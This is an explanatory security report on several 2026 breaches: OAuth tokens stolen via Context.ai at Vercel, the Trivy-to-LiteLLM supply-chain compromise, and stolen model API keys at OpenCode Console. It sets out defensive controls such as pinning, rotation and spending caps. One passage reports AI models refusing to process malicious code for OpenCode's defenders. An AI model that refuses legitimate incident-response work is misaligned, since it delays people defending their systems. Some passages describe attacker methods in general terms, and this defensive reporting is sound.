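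Users often face an all-or-nothing choice on such screens. Google (2026) has been changing this for some kinds of application, and in January it gave more of its chat service's add-ons a screen where users choose which data the add-on may access. This helps only users who choose to limit access, and someone who wants an AI agent to work across their mail, calendar and files has a reason to tick everything.

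The grant can long outlast the user's interest in the tool, because Google's refresh tokens normally have no fixed end date. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) lists what makes one stop working: the user or an administrator revokes it, nobody uses it for six months, the application collects too many tokens for the same user, or the user changes their password and the token covers Gmail. An employee who tries an assistant in June and forgets it by July may still have a live grant the next spring if the vendor's software keeps renewing it.

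Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that a new password cancels tokens with access to mail, except those of scripts written in Google's Apps Script. Tokens that read only files or calendars remain valid, so Trend Micro's statement that OAuth tokens survive a password change holds for them. A security team that resets a password after a suspected compromise should also revoke the access of applications connected to the account.

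Context.ai could have acted sooner too. Shutting down a server does not cancel a token that someone has already copied from it. Context.ai does not mention revoking its users' tokens in March, and it was only on 19 April, at least 19 days after it had stopped the intrusion, that it learned the intruder had probably taken them. A company that finds an intruder near a store of tokens can revoke them all that day, without waiting for proof of theft. Its users then have to reconnect, which is a minor inconvenience.

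### Making applications ask first

Google already offered the control that Vercel seems not to have had in place. In Google's settings, administrators can restrict "unconfigured" applications, meaning those their company has not reviewed. They can let employees connect any of these applications (the default), only those that ask for no more than a name, email address and profile picture, or none.

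A company that wants approval before connection would proceed roughly like this:

1. The administrator opens the list of applications that have already accessed company data. It shows how many employees use each one and which Google services it draws on. New entries take a day or two to appear.
2. They decide on each application in the list. "Trusted" opens all Google data to it, "Limited" opens only services that the company has not restricted, "Specific Google data" opens only the scopes the administrator names, and "Blocked" opens nothing.
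3. They switch the setting for unconfigured applications to one of the two stricter options.
4. An employee who then tries a new tool gets a refusal with a button to request access, and the request goes to the administrator.

The order matters because the setting in step 3 applies to attempts to sign in, and old grants have to be handled separately. One way is to restrict a whole service, such as Gmail. Google then revokes the tokens of every application that the company has not marked as trusted.

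The request button dates from August 2025, more than half a year before the Vercel breach. Google's *Approval workflow for enterprise users to request access to unconfigured apps* (2025) announced that the button would be on by default. But employees see it only after Google blocks an app, and Google doesn't block any unconfigured apps under the default setting for them.

Requiring approval might not have prevented the breach, because an administrator could have approved Context.ai and a thief could then have stolen the approved token. Limiting the app to "Specific Google data" would at least have narrowed what the token could reach. Somebody also has to review the requests, and employees who wait too long may instead paste company data into a personal account, where their employer can't see it.

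The list of connected applications is useful even without approval. SpecterOps, which sells software that maps how an attacker could move between accounts, argues in *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can't Wait* (2026) that the employee's click made Vercel's security depend on Context.ai's servers and its staff's laptops, and that nobody had assessed this dependency. SpecterOps writes that least privilege would have reduced the harm, but rightly adds that it doesn't tell a company which tools its employees have connected. After the breach, Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's Google application so that other companies could check whether their staff had connected it, which an administrator with the list could do in minutes.

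### Secrets that can be read back

Suppose an online bookshop runs on Vercel and needs a password for its database. A programmer saves the password at Vercel as an environment variable, which is a name paired with a value. The code refers only to the name, and Vercel supplies the value when it builds or runs the program. This keeps the password out of the source code, where anyone with a copy could read it.

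Vercel can store the value as a readable or a write-only variable. People with access to the project can look up a readable variable in the settings. A write-only variable still reaches the program, but Vercel does not show it again, even to the person who entered it, so someone who forgets a write-only password has to replace it. Vercel's *Secret env vars*, a lesson for developers, gives the example of someone who opens the settings while sharing their screen on a video call and exposes a readable secret to everyone watching. An intruder in an employee's account can also see the readable secrets that the employee can see.

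Encryption at rest does not remove this difference, although reports on the breach have confused the two. It makes the copies on a disk unreadable without a key, but it does not stop an intruder who uses an account for which the system decrypts values on request. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote that the company stores all customers' variables "fully encrypted at rest". Trend Micro attributed to Rauch the claim that variables without the "sensitive" mark were not encrypted at rest, but quoted him saying the opposite in the same article. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* also described the stolen credentials as unencrypted. Vercel's version is more credible because its bulletin describes an intruder who decrypted the values, and its manual already described all variables as encrypted before the breach.

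Write-only storage also has limits. The program must receive the secret to use it, so anyone who can change the program can make it print the secret. This is a good reason for Vercel's advice that customers look for unexpected deployments (newly released versions of their software). Programs also leak secrets by accident. Since July 2026 Vercel has blanked out sensitive values in its build logs, but only values of 32 characters or more (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*), so a short database password can still appear there.

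### Why so many secrets stayed readable

Vercel had offered write-only variables for years before the breach. According to Vercel's *Sensitive Environment Variables* in September 2024, developers had to tick a box when creating a variable to make it write-only. A team's owner could choose to require this protection for all new variables in live and preview versions of the software. It wasn't available for development variables, which are used in the copies that programmers run on their own machines.

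Rauch described the exposed variables as ones that customers could "designate" as non-sensitive. In practice, variables were non-sensitive by default. Developers had little reason to change this, since Vercel's *Environment Variables* documentation called ordinary variables safe for sensitive data such as tokens. Trend Micro argues that few people adopt a protection that they must switch on separately for every secret. That is plausible, though Vercel has not published what share of its customers' secrets was marked sensitive.

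Some customers tried to protect their secrets and could not. *Cannot set Integration Environment Variables to Sensitive* (rubenruger-3373, 2026), posted on Vercel's forum on 20 April, describes one customer's problem with secrets copied in automatically from Doppler, a separate service for storing them. The customer reported that the secrets were hidden in Doppler but readable in Vercel, and that Vercel would not let the customer mark them sensitive.

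Google's default let Vercel's employees connect any application, and Vercel's default similarly left its customers' keys readable. Both companies offered a stricter setting, but their customers had to know about it and turn it on before anything went wrong.

### What Vercel changed

In April 2026 Vercel changed its command-line tool so that new variables for live and preview versions are sensitive unless the developer opts out. It later replaced the tick box on its website with a choice between two types. According to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, Config variables are readable, Secret variables are write-only, and secrets are now allowed in development too. Developers can no longer leave a password readable by overlooking a box, but they can still choose the wrong type.

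In the redesign, Vercel also deprecated the rule that let a team's owner require write-only storage for every new live or preview variable, on the grounds that it forced ordinary settings to be secrets as well. An optional replacement requires a secret's value in the live version to differ from its value elsewhere. This keeps a leaked test password from opening the live database but doesn't stop a developer from saving the live password as Config. In September 2026, Vercel's general manual page, *Environment variables*, still described variables visible to any project member as safe for tokens.

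A stolen write-only secret is as useful to a thief as any other, so storing fewer secrets is better still. In August 2026 Vercel launched a service that gives programs short-lived tokens for outside systems on request, using each program's workload identity to verify it. Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko (2026) present the service in *The end of credential sprawl for agents* and concede that a vault makes a long-lived token harder to steal but no less dangerous once stolen. Their post advertises a product, and how narrowly that product can limit a token depends on the outside system.

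### What to ask of a vendor

A customer can ask its vendor for a list of the third-party applications connected to staff accounts, with each application's scopes, the person responsible for it and the date of its last review. A vendor that uses Google Workspace can download most of this as a file. A vendor that considers the list confidential can show it on a call, or at least confirm that it exists and say when someone last removed an entry.

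A vendor can easily show that applications need approval by default. During the same call, an ordinary employee tries to connect a harmless application that nobody has reviewed, and Google should block it. This is better evidence than a written policy against unapproved tools, which Vercel's employee could have broken with one click.

The customer can test how a vendor protects stored secrets by saving a dummy password in the product and trying to read it back through the website, the API and any command-line tool. The command-line test is worth running at Vercel too, because its April release notes say the tool cannot retrieve sensitive values but also list the command that downloads variables among the uses that still receive them. The customer should also ask whether write-only storage is the default and whether it covers secrets added through integrations.

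If a secret leaks, a Vercel customer has to create a new key, save it in the settings, redeploy the software and then revoke the old key where it was issued. The redeployment is necessary because a changed variable applies only to new deployments. Deleting the Vercel project does not revoke the old key.

Notice of breaches at the vendor's own suppliers is the hardest of these requests to fulfil. In March, Context.ai told one customer it had identified as affected. Vercel wasn't a customer, and Context.ai did not yet know about the tokens. A contract should therefore require the vendor to report a breach at any company whose software can reach the vendor's systems, including tools employees signed up for themselves, without waiting for proof that the customer's data is involved. Trunk's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026) is a good model. Trunk, a Vercel customer, told its own customers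 about the breach and replaced all the credentials it had stored at Vercel, whether or not it had marked them sensitive.

Warnings can also come from the company that issued a key. One Vercel customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, reported that OpenAI had sent an alert about a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, and that the key had existed only at Vercel. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single public report and does not prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then. A customer who gets such an alert should still replace the key the same day and ask every vendor that held it what happened.

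## Trivy, LiteLLM and Mercor, 2026: service accounts in the build pipeline

In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP collected credentials from many companies. It took over a service account used to release Trivy, a free security scanner, and other companies' build pipelines automatically fetched and ran the altered scanner. No one had to approve anything, whereas the intruder at Vercel had relied on a permission granted by one employee. One of the pipelines belonged to LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway, and the attack on LiteLLM led to a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers.

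### What a pipeline's accounts can do

A build pipeline typically starts when a programmer saves a change to the source code, and it often finishes without anyone watching. Most of its steps use a service account or a stored secret:

1. The pipeline copies the source code, with a token that can read the code and sometimes change it.
2. It downloads the outside tools and libraries that the software needs.
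3. It runs tests, which may require passwords for databases and keys for AI models.
4. A scanner such as Trivy looks for known security flaws.
5. The pipeline uploads the finished package to a registry, a store from which others install software, with a publishing token.
6. It puts the new version into service, with a cloud credential that can replace running software. At an AI developer, the same kind of account can replace the model that customers use.

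Pipelines commonly pass secrets to programs as environment variables, the same kind of setting that the intruder read at Vercel. If all the steps share one environment, every program in it can read every secret. The scanner in step 4 can then read the publishing token for step 5, even though it doesn't need it. Anyone who alters the scanner can use that token to publish software under the company's name.

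### Trivy: two clean-ups that left a way in

Trivy belongs to Aqua Security, which also sells commercial security products. The timeline in Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) begins in late February, when attackers exploited a faulty setting in Trivy's GitHub automation and stole a privileged access token. On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked.

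The official vulnerability record, as Mondoo reproduces it, describes a second possible gap. The team did not revoke all the credentials at once, and replacing them took a few days. Anyone who still had a working token in that time could have used it to read the new secrets. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Aqua's own explanation requires only that the team missed a credential.

The attackers returned on 19 March and, at 17:43 UTC, redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that points to a particular state of the code, and a pipeline that refers to a tag runs whatever code the tag points to at that moment. (One passage of Aqua's statement gives 75 tags, and *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026), an early analysis for the security company BoostSecurity, gives 75 of 76.) The attackers also used aqua-bot, a service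 account with access to Trivy's release process, to publish an altered version of the scanner itself. Pipelines that ran the altered code still produced scan results, so nothing looked wrong.

Aqua says it contained the attack at 20:38 that evening, although some altered code stayed available until 05:40 the next morning. This second clean-up failed, as the first had. On 22 March the attackers published two more altered versions on Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software, and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

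### From the scanner to LiteLLM

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses in their own pipeline: all its steps shared one environment, that environment held the credentials for publishing releases as fixed secrets, and the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a known version. The pipeline therefore installed an altered version of the scanner, which could read the shared environment, including the token LiteLLM used to publish to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python software.

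On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attackers published an altered version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, and soon afterwards another, 1.82.8. Reports disagree about how they published them. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* quotes a description saying the altered releases came from LiteLLM's own build system. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the initial evidence was that the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. A direct upload is more likely, since LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source and the official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), also attributes the releases to an exposed token. The difference matters because checks inside a pipeline cannot stop packages that are uploaded directly.

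The discovery was partly luck. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, a mistake in the attackers' code made an engineer's computer run out of memory shortly after it had installed the package. The engineer traced the fault to LiteLLM, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. Without that mistake, D, the time until somebody notices, could have been much longer.

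### How long, and how many

LiteLLM says the altered versions were online for about 40 minutes, and most news reports repeat this. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI stopped offering them. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and other evidence supports the longer period. The first user report arrived 79 minutes after the upload, well after the 40 minutes would have ended. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the altered versions. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or 60,000 to 80,000 in 40 minutes, so 119,000 is too many for the shorter period even if every user had received an altered copy.

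Download counts do not show how many organisations were affected, because an automated pipeline may download the same package many times a day. Estimates of the number of affected organisations came only in August. *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026), by the security company CloudSEK, estimates that more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 pipelines were affected. CloudSEK worked from files that the attackers had captured and that it obtained from confidential sources. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) uses a lower number in its headline and describes the 434,000 as files, not pipelines. CloudSEK cautions that its figures show possible exposure and do not prove that anyone broke into a given organisation.

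These numbers are also a poor measure of how many organisations were exposed through LiteLLM. SOCRadar, another security company, examined 2,188 of the organisation records one by one in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). It found that 2,085 of them (95%) show data stolen before 24 March, when the altered LiteLLM did not yet exist. Those organisations must have lost that data through Trivy or another part of the campaign, which leaves 103 that LiteLLM could have exposed first. The earliest record dates from 18:05 on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers redirected Trivy's tags.

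The best-documented victim, the European Commission, also ran the altered Trivy. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, found that the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. The key also carried management rights over other accounts, which a scanner such as Trivy does not need. The attackers used it to attach a new key to an existing user, which made them harder to detect. The Commission's security team received the first alerts on 24 March and secured the account the next day. By then the attackers had copied about 92 GB of compressed data from websites that the Commission hosts for up to 71 clients. Another group published the data on 28 March.

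Other organisations may never learn whether they lost anything. On 2 July the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) warned that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the theft, and asked affected organisations to keep their pipeline logs. But CloudSEK notes that GitHub deletes such logs after 90 days by default, so those from 24 March would have disappeared around 22 June. A company that first investigated after the FBI's warning might have had no logs left to check, and the safe course was to replace every credential its pipeline had held in March.

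### Why a gateway is a concentrated target

A company that uses models from several developers can keep its API keys in an AI gateway instead of in each program. The programs send their requests to the gateway, which forwards each one to the right model. This is sensible access control because the company can log all requests together and replace a key without changing every program. However, anyone who controls the gateway can get the keys.

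LiteLLM can connect to more than 100 model providers. It holds API keys for services such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and may also hold credentials for Amazon's and Google's clouds, where many companies rent their models. CloudSEK points out that these keys and credentials give very different levels of access. A thief with a key for one model service can run up a bill or resell the access. A cloud credential with broad scope may also give the thief access to databases and other systems unrelated to AI.

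The altered versions searched the whole machine, not only the gateway's settings. According to LiteLLM, they looked for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to servers) and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Some affected companies may not have known they had LiteLLM, because several popular tools for building AI agents install it as a component.

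The campaign as a whole collected far more than model keys. Of the 2,188 organisations in SOCRadar's data, 321 exposed Amazon access keys, 309 tokens for the code service GitLab, and 157 OpenAI keys. Most of these thefts happened in the Trivy stage, so the figures mainly reflect the credentials held in pipelines rather than gateways.

### What Mercor confirmed

Mercor hires experts to produce training data for AI developers, and its customers included OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported on 2 April that Mercor had confirmed a major data breach. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks for security staff, Mercor was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge that the campaign had harmed it.

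Mercor confirmed that the breach was connected to LiteLLM and said that it had acted to contain the breach and that outside experts were investigating. It did not at first confirm what the attackers had taken. A second criminal group, Lapsus$, claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 GB of source code. The Record, a security news site, asked Mercor's spokesperson about the claim but did not immediately get an answer. Some of the information from the breach later helped outsiders find a restricted Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

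An AI developer that hired Mercor thus depended on a credential at Aqua Security, three suppliers away. A questionnaire about Mercor's own passwords and staff accounts would not have revealed this dependency. A better question is which outside software runs where Mercor keeps credentials, and what keeps that software at a known version.

### Revoking every credential at once

Complete and simultaneous rotation on 1 March would probably have ended the attack before it reached anyone outside Aqua. The order of the steps matters. Suppose a thief has a token that can read a pipeline's stored secrets. If the team replaces the publishing token on Monday, the cloud key on Tuesday and the thief's token on Wednesday, the thief has two days to copy the new publishing token and a day to copy the new cloud key. A safer sequence is:

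1. Stop the pipeline and list every credential that it could reach, including any that people created by hand.
2. Revoke all of them before creating a single replacement.
3. Check that the old credentials fail, and look for accounts or keys that the intruder added.
4. Create new credentials and restart the pipeline.

The European Commission's case shows why the third step is necessary. Revoking only the stolen key would have left the attackers' new key working. In the formula W = min(L, D + R), R ends only when every credential the attackers hold has stopped working.

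The drawback is that nobody can release software in the meantime, which is awkward when customers are waiting for an urgent fix. A vendor can shorten the interruption by keeping a current list of its pipeline's credentials. It can then revoke them within an hour and afterwards show a customer the list, with the time each one stopped working.

### Publishing without a stored token

LiteLLM's publishing token was valuable because it worked for a long time and from anywhere. PyPI offers a replacement called Trusted Publishers, which applies workload identity to software releases. The owner of a package names the pipeline that may publish it, and PyPI gives that pipeline a short-lived token for each release, so there is no publishing token to steal between releases.

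This would have kept the altered scanner from leading to an altered LiteLLM, provided the scanning step could not request a publishing token itself. LiteLLM adopted the system after the attack. Its pipeline ran on CircleCI, which is not among the four platforms PyPI lists as supported, so the company prepared a new publishing process on GitHub. The old tokens must also be revoked.

The attackers used aqua-bot to start Trivy's release automation. Short-lived credentials would not have protected Trivy's own users, because a trusted pipeline receives a valid token no matter who starts it.

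### Holding dependencies to a fixed version

A dependency is outside software that a program or pipeline needs. Pinning a dependency means specifying the exact version to install instead of automatically taking the newest. Pinning would have stopped the attack from spreading at two points: LiteLLM's pipeline would have kept using an older, clean version of Trivy, and LiteLLM's users would have kept an older, clean version of LiteLLM.

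There is good evidence for pinning dependencies, because some LiteLLM users had pinned dependencies and others did not. Customers who ran the company's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway with its dependencies pinned, were unaffected. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time were unpinned and fetched the newest version.

Specifying a version by its tag gives weak protection, because the tag can be moved to different code. Many of Trivy's users had relied on tags, and the attackers moved them. GitHub even displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. The reliable method is to pin to a hash, a long number computed from the contents of the code. If anyone changes the contents, the hash no longer matches and the pipeline rejects the code. Both Aqua and the FBI now recommend pinning to a hash.

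Pinned software still needs updates, and each update could install something harmful. Waiting before installing a new release reduces this risk. PyPI gives three days as an example, and the FBI suggests a minimum age of seven days for new packages. Either wait would have been long enough to avoid the altered LiteLLM, which was online for under three hours. But waiting works only if someone else installs the package earlier and notices the problem, and it delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes an exception for them.

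### A scanner that cannot publish

Separate accounts for testing and release would have limited the damage even if LiteLLM had installed the altered Trivy. A scanner only has to read the code, so it can run in its own environment with its own account, where it cannot access the publishing credentials. LiteLLM has since divided its pipeline into four isolated parts, for tests of single components, tests of the whole system, security scans and publishing. It published its first release from the new pipeline, version 1.83.0, on 30 March.

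Aqua applies the same idea more strictly to its commercial products, which it builds outside GitHub with separate code, secrets and signing systems. It adopts changes from the free Trivy only after a delay and a security review. Aqua reports no sign that the attack affected the commercial products. The free scanner lacked these controls, although it had access to secrets in thousands of pipelines.

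Even in an isolated environment, a test of an AI gateway may need a real model key, which an altered tool in that environment can steal. A key used only for tests, with a low spending limit, keeps the loss small.

### A second person for every release

Two-person approval means whoever starts a release cannot also approve it. PyPI recommends a form of this for projects on GitHub, in which the pipeline pauses before publishing until someone reviews the release. If Trivy had required approval from a person, aqua-bot could have started the release on 19 March but not finished it.

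Approval has to cover every route by which software reaches users. It would not have stopped the attackers from redirecting Trivy's tags. Preventing that requires a separate rule against moving tags. Nor would it have stopped the direct upload of LiteLLM, unless PyPI accepted the package only from the approved pipeline. An attacker can also turn off the approval rule if the stolen account has permission to change it.

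Reviewers also need something to check, because a person who gets twenty requests a day will soon approve them out of habit. In LiteLLM's case, comparing the packages with the public source would have been enough, since the altered packages contained code that the source did not. A program can make that comparison and show the reviewer any difference. A customer can ask the vendor to demonstrate the control by starting a harmless test release with a service account and showing that the release stops.

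### The same controls for a model pipeline

An AI developer's model pipeline resembles a software pipeline. It collects training data, trains a model, stores the result in a model registry, evaluates it and deploys it to customers. The accounts can be divided along the same lines:

| Account | What it needs | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Permission to add new data to a holding area | Permission to change data that someone has approved |
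| Training | Approved data; permission to add a new model to the registry | Permission to overwrite older models or deploy any |
| Evaluation | One candidate model; permission to record test results | Permission to change or approve the model |
| Release | Permission to sign a model that two people have approved | Outside tools in the same environment |
| Deployment | Signed models; permission to put them into service | The signing key; permission to change the registry |

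The evaluation account needs particular care because it is in the same position as Trivy. It often runs third-party tools, and it must read the whole model to test it. An altered evaluation tool could copy the model weights, so its environment should have no open connection to the internet. An altered version of LiteLLM could also have arrived on the same machine as a model registry. SOCRadar lists MLflow, which many teams use to track and store their models, among the programs that could install LiteLLM as a component.

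The other controls carry over with few changes. The developer pins evaluation tools and training software to hashes, gives each run a short-lived credential, and requires a second person's approval before a new model reaches customers. After a break-in, it revokes the credentials of all five accounts at the same time.

Signing a model file helps protect it from tampering between approval and deployment. The release account computes a hash of the approved file and signs the hash with a private key. Before the deployment system loads the file, it computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed any part of the file, the check fails and the system refuses to load it. The FBI recommends checking hashes and signatures automatically before a pipeline publishes or deploys anything. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images.

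The attack on Trivy suggests that such checks can work. The attackers' forged code changes lacked the GitHub signature that the genuine ones carried, so a pipeline that accepted only signed code would have rejected them. But a signature proves only that a file is the one the key's owner approved. If somebody corrupted the training data beforehand, the developer will sign a corrupted model, so the data needs its own hashes and approvals. The signing key also has to stay out of the pipeline's shared environment, because Aqua found that signing keys were among the things the attackers had tried to steal using aqua-bot.

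## OpenCode Console and the trade in stolen model access, 2026

OpenCode is a free programming tool in which an AI agent writes and edits code, using models from whichever developer the user chooses. Its maker also runs OpenCode Console, an optional hosted service for teams. In October 2026 an intruder got into an old system at OpenCode and may have taken API keys that teams had stored in Console. The altered LiteLLM packages had also put such keys at risk in March, but this time some of the keys' owners had bills to pay by the next morning.

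Console is a small AI gateway. A team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key there once, and Console attaches the key to each member's requests. Members never see the key, so they can't take it with them when they leave. But a second company now also holds the key.

### Charges overnight

*OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the intruder entered the system on the night of 16 October, when OpenCode was already shutting it down. The next morning, OpenCode emailed the 1.4% of Console users it considered affected, all of whom had linked an outside provider, and told them to revoke their keys. People who used only the local program were not at risk, because it keeps its keys on the user's own computer.

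Some users had already noticed unexpected spending. One got spending alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before bedtime. Another reported losing $281 at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic, and a third reported losing $1,700. These are the users' own figures, and OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used a key.

According to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026), Anthropic revoked the keys it considered compromised, Google suspended projects that showed signs of misuse, and OpenAI said it was refunding the credits used in the attack. A provider can cut off a stolen key faster than anyone else because it issued the key and sees every request, but doing so also stops the owner's programs that use the key.

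Console itself offered no such protection. Deleting a key there removes only OpenCode's copy, so the thief's copy still works. Teams can also set budgets in Console, but it counts only requests that pass through it, and a thief sends requests straight to the provider.

### What OpenCode has not explained

OpenCode has not said what the old system was, how the intruder got in, when the access began, how many keys the system held or how it stored them. It also has not said how many people 1.4% represents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* notes that OpenCode's founder claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but that number covers all of OpenCode's users and does not show how many of them use Console.

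Later statements added little about the cause. On 18 October the co-founder Dax Raad wrote that attackers had been trying to get into OpenCode's systems continuously for 48 hours. He also said that the team's analysis of the malicious code was unexpectedly delayed because the code triggered the safety filters of the AI models they were using, which refused to process it. OpenAI then admitted OpenCode to a programme that gives verified defenders access to less restricted models. A vendor that relies on AI for incident response would do well to arrange such access beforehand.

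OpenCode called the breach "related to a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means collecting a model's answers in huge numbers to train a rival model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that stealing API keys is a cyberattack, not distillation, and that nobody had explained how the traffic related to training. Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* reproduces the post. OpenCode's description could be right, since Anthropic had said in September that the labs behind such campaigns use stolen API keys, among other means. But thieves also steal keys to resell the access, and the public evidence fits that just as well. The key's owner gets the same bill in either case, but the providers could probably tell which it was from what the thieves asked the models.

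### Who steals model access, and who buys it

Two weeks after the breach, Google and Mandiant published *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). LLMjacking means running language models on someone else's account. Mandiant had handled several such cases during the year, in finance, retail, technology and transport. In some cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off access.

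Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* summarises how the thieves got in. Most often they started with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key or an active session token. In several cases the victim wasn't using the cloud provider's AI services, and the intruders switched them on. Other thieves found model endpoints that companies had left open to the internet. One group collected API keys from public code on GitHub and tested each with a request too small to set off an alert.

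GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 exposed secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. The number of active developers on public GitHub grew by 33% over the same period, so having more developers explains only part of the rise. When GitGuardian rechecked the valid secrets of all kinds that it had detected in 2025, 77% still worked.

The people who steal access often leave the selling to others. Google describes services it calls LLM Mixers, which pool stolen access and resell it by subscription. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of leading models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google infers from the price that Jet Night can profit only with stolen keys. The low price alone could also mean that customers get a cheaper model than advertised, but Jet Night has announced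 several outages, which would make sense if victims kept revoking its keys.

Unit 42 describes a large grey market of "transfer stations", which sell access at a fraction of the retail price to people who find the models too expensive or live where the developers don't offer them. Average prices for stolen accounts on criminal markets more than doubled in 2026, according to Google research reported by the news site SecurityBrief US.

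### How fast the money goes

In the most extreme case Google describes, a supplier of Jet Night used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. If the bill is rounded up to $1 million, that is about $2 a call and at least $125,000 an hour.

If the victim had set a hard cap of $5,000 a day, the provider would have refused all further requests once the day's charges reached that amount. At their average rate, the thieves would have reached the cap in 2 minutes and 24 seconds, after about 2,500 calls, and the victim would have lost half a percent of what it actually lost.

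An alert at $5,000 would have gone out at the same moment, but an alert only sends a message. The charges continue until somebody reads it, works out which key is responsible and revokes it. The formula for the thief's window W, the time from theft to expiry or revocation, can be extended to money. Let r be the rate of spending, C the amount left under the cap, and d the delay before the provider enforces the cap. The loss is then

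loss = min(r × W, C + r × d).

An alert can only shorten W. A cap limits the loss even if W is very long, provided that d is short.

| Control in place | Time until the calls stop | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap of $5,000 a day, enforced at once | 2.4 minutes | $5,000 |
| The same cap, enforced ten minutes late | 12.4 minutes | about $26,000 |
| Alert at $5,000, key revoked an hour later | 62.4 minutes | $130,000 |
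| Hard cap of $150,000 a month, none of it used yet | 72 minutes | $150,000 |
| Alert at $5,000, nobody awake to read it | nearly 8 hours | about $1 million |

The averages leave out some variation, since thieves may start slowly and speed up once they know a key works. A cap stops the customer's own programs as well as the thief's, so a hospital or a bank may prefer a higher cap for its live service and a low one everywhere else.

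### The caps that providers offer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer hard spending caps, but by the month rather than by the day.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard spending cap | Monthly, for the organisation or one project | Monthly, for one workspace | Monthly, for one project |
| Rate limits the customer can set | Per project and model | Per workspace and model | Google sets limits by account tier |

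OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that enforcement is not instantaneous and that spending can slightly exceed the cap. The limit stops requests only if the customer turns on enforcement. According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, its caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for any usage during the delay. In the Jet Night case, a ten-minute delay would have cost more than $20,000.

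A monthly cap protects small customers well. The Hacker News (2026) reported a user's claim that a stolen Google key had run up $82,314 over two days in February, on an account that normally cost $180 a month. A cap of $500 would have covered that user's normal spending and, even with the ten-minute delay, limited the loss to around $800 at the theft's average rate. But a company that spends thousands of dollars a day needs a monthly cap so high that a theft early in the month can use up most of it in an hour or two. The company's own programs then stay blocked until somebody raises the limit.

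OpenAI customers who pay in advance can get closer to a daily spending cap by buying a few days' credit at a time and turning off automatic top-ups. Requests fail when the credit runs out, so someone has to buy more before then to avoid an interruption.

Customers should check their spending caps periodically, because providers change how they work. In May 2024 the programmer Simon Willison welcomed a new OpenAI setting that rejected requests above a project's monthly limit (Willison (2024)). Later the limit only triggered alerts. Torii, which sells subscription management software, writes that OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. Torii is a weak source, but posts on OpenAI's forum confirm that OpenAI went without hard caps for a time. In one of them, *Should all users have hard spending caps?*, a customer whose former developer had abused a key found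 that OpenAI allowed the account to spend $200,000 a month, although its usual bill was about $200.

An intruder with a cloud credential can also exploit gaps in spend caps. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project. A company is unlikely to have capped a service it never used, and intruders switched on services of this kind in several of Mandiant's cases. Few accounts should therefore have permission to switch on AI services or change a cap, and a program's service account should have neither permission. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical security event.

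### One key for each use

A company that uses one key for everything has to choose between a spending cap too high to protect it and one that stops its own work, a problem it can solve with separate keys. For example, a software company could give Console a key from an OpenAI project created only for Console, with a cap of $300 a month, and use keys from two other projects for its customer service assistant and its tests. If a thief got the Console key, the company would lose about $300 and the assistant would keep running.

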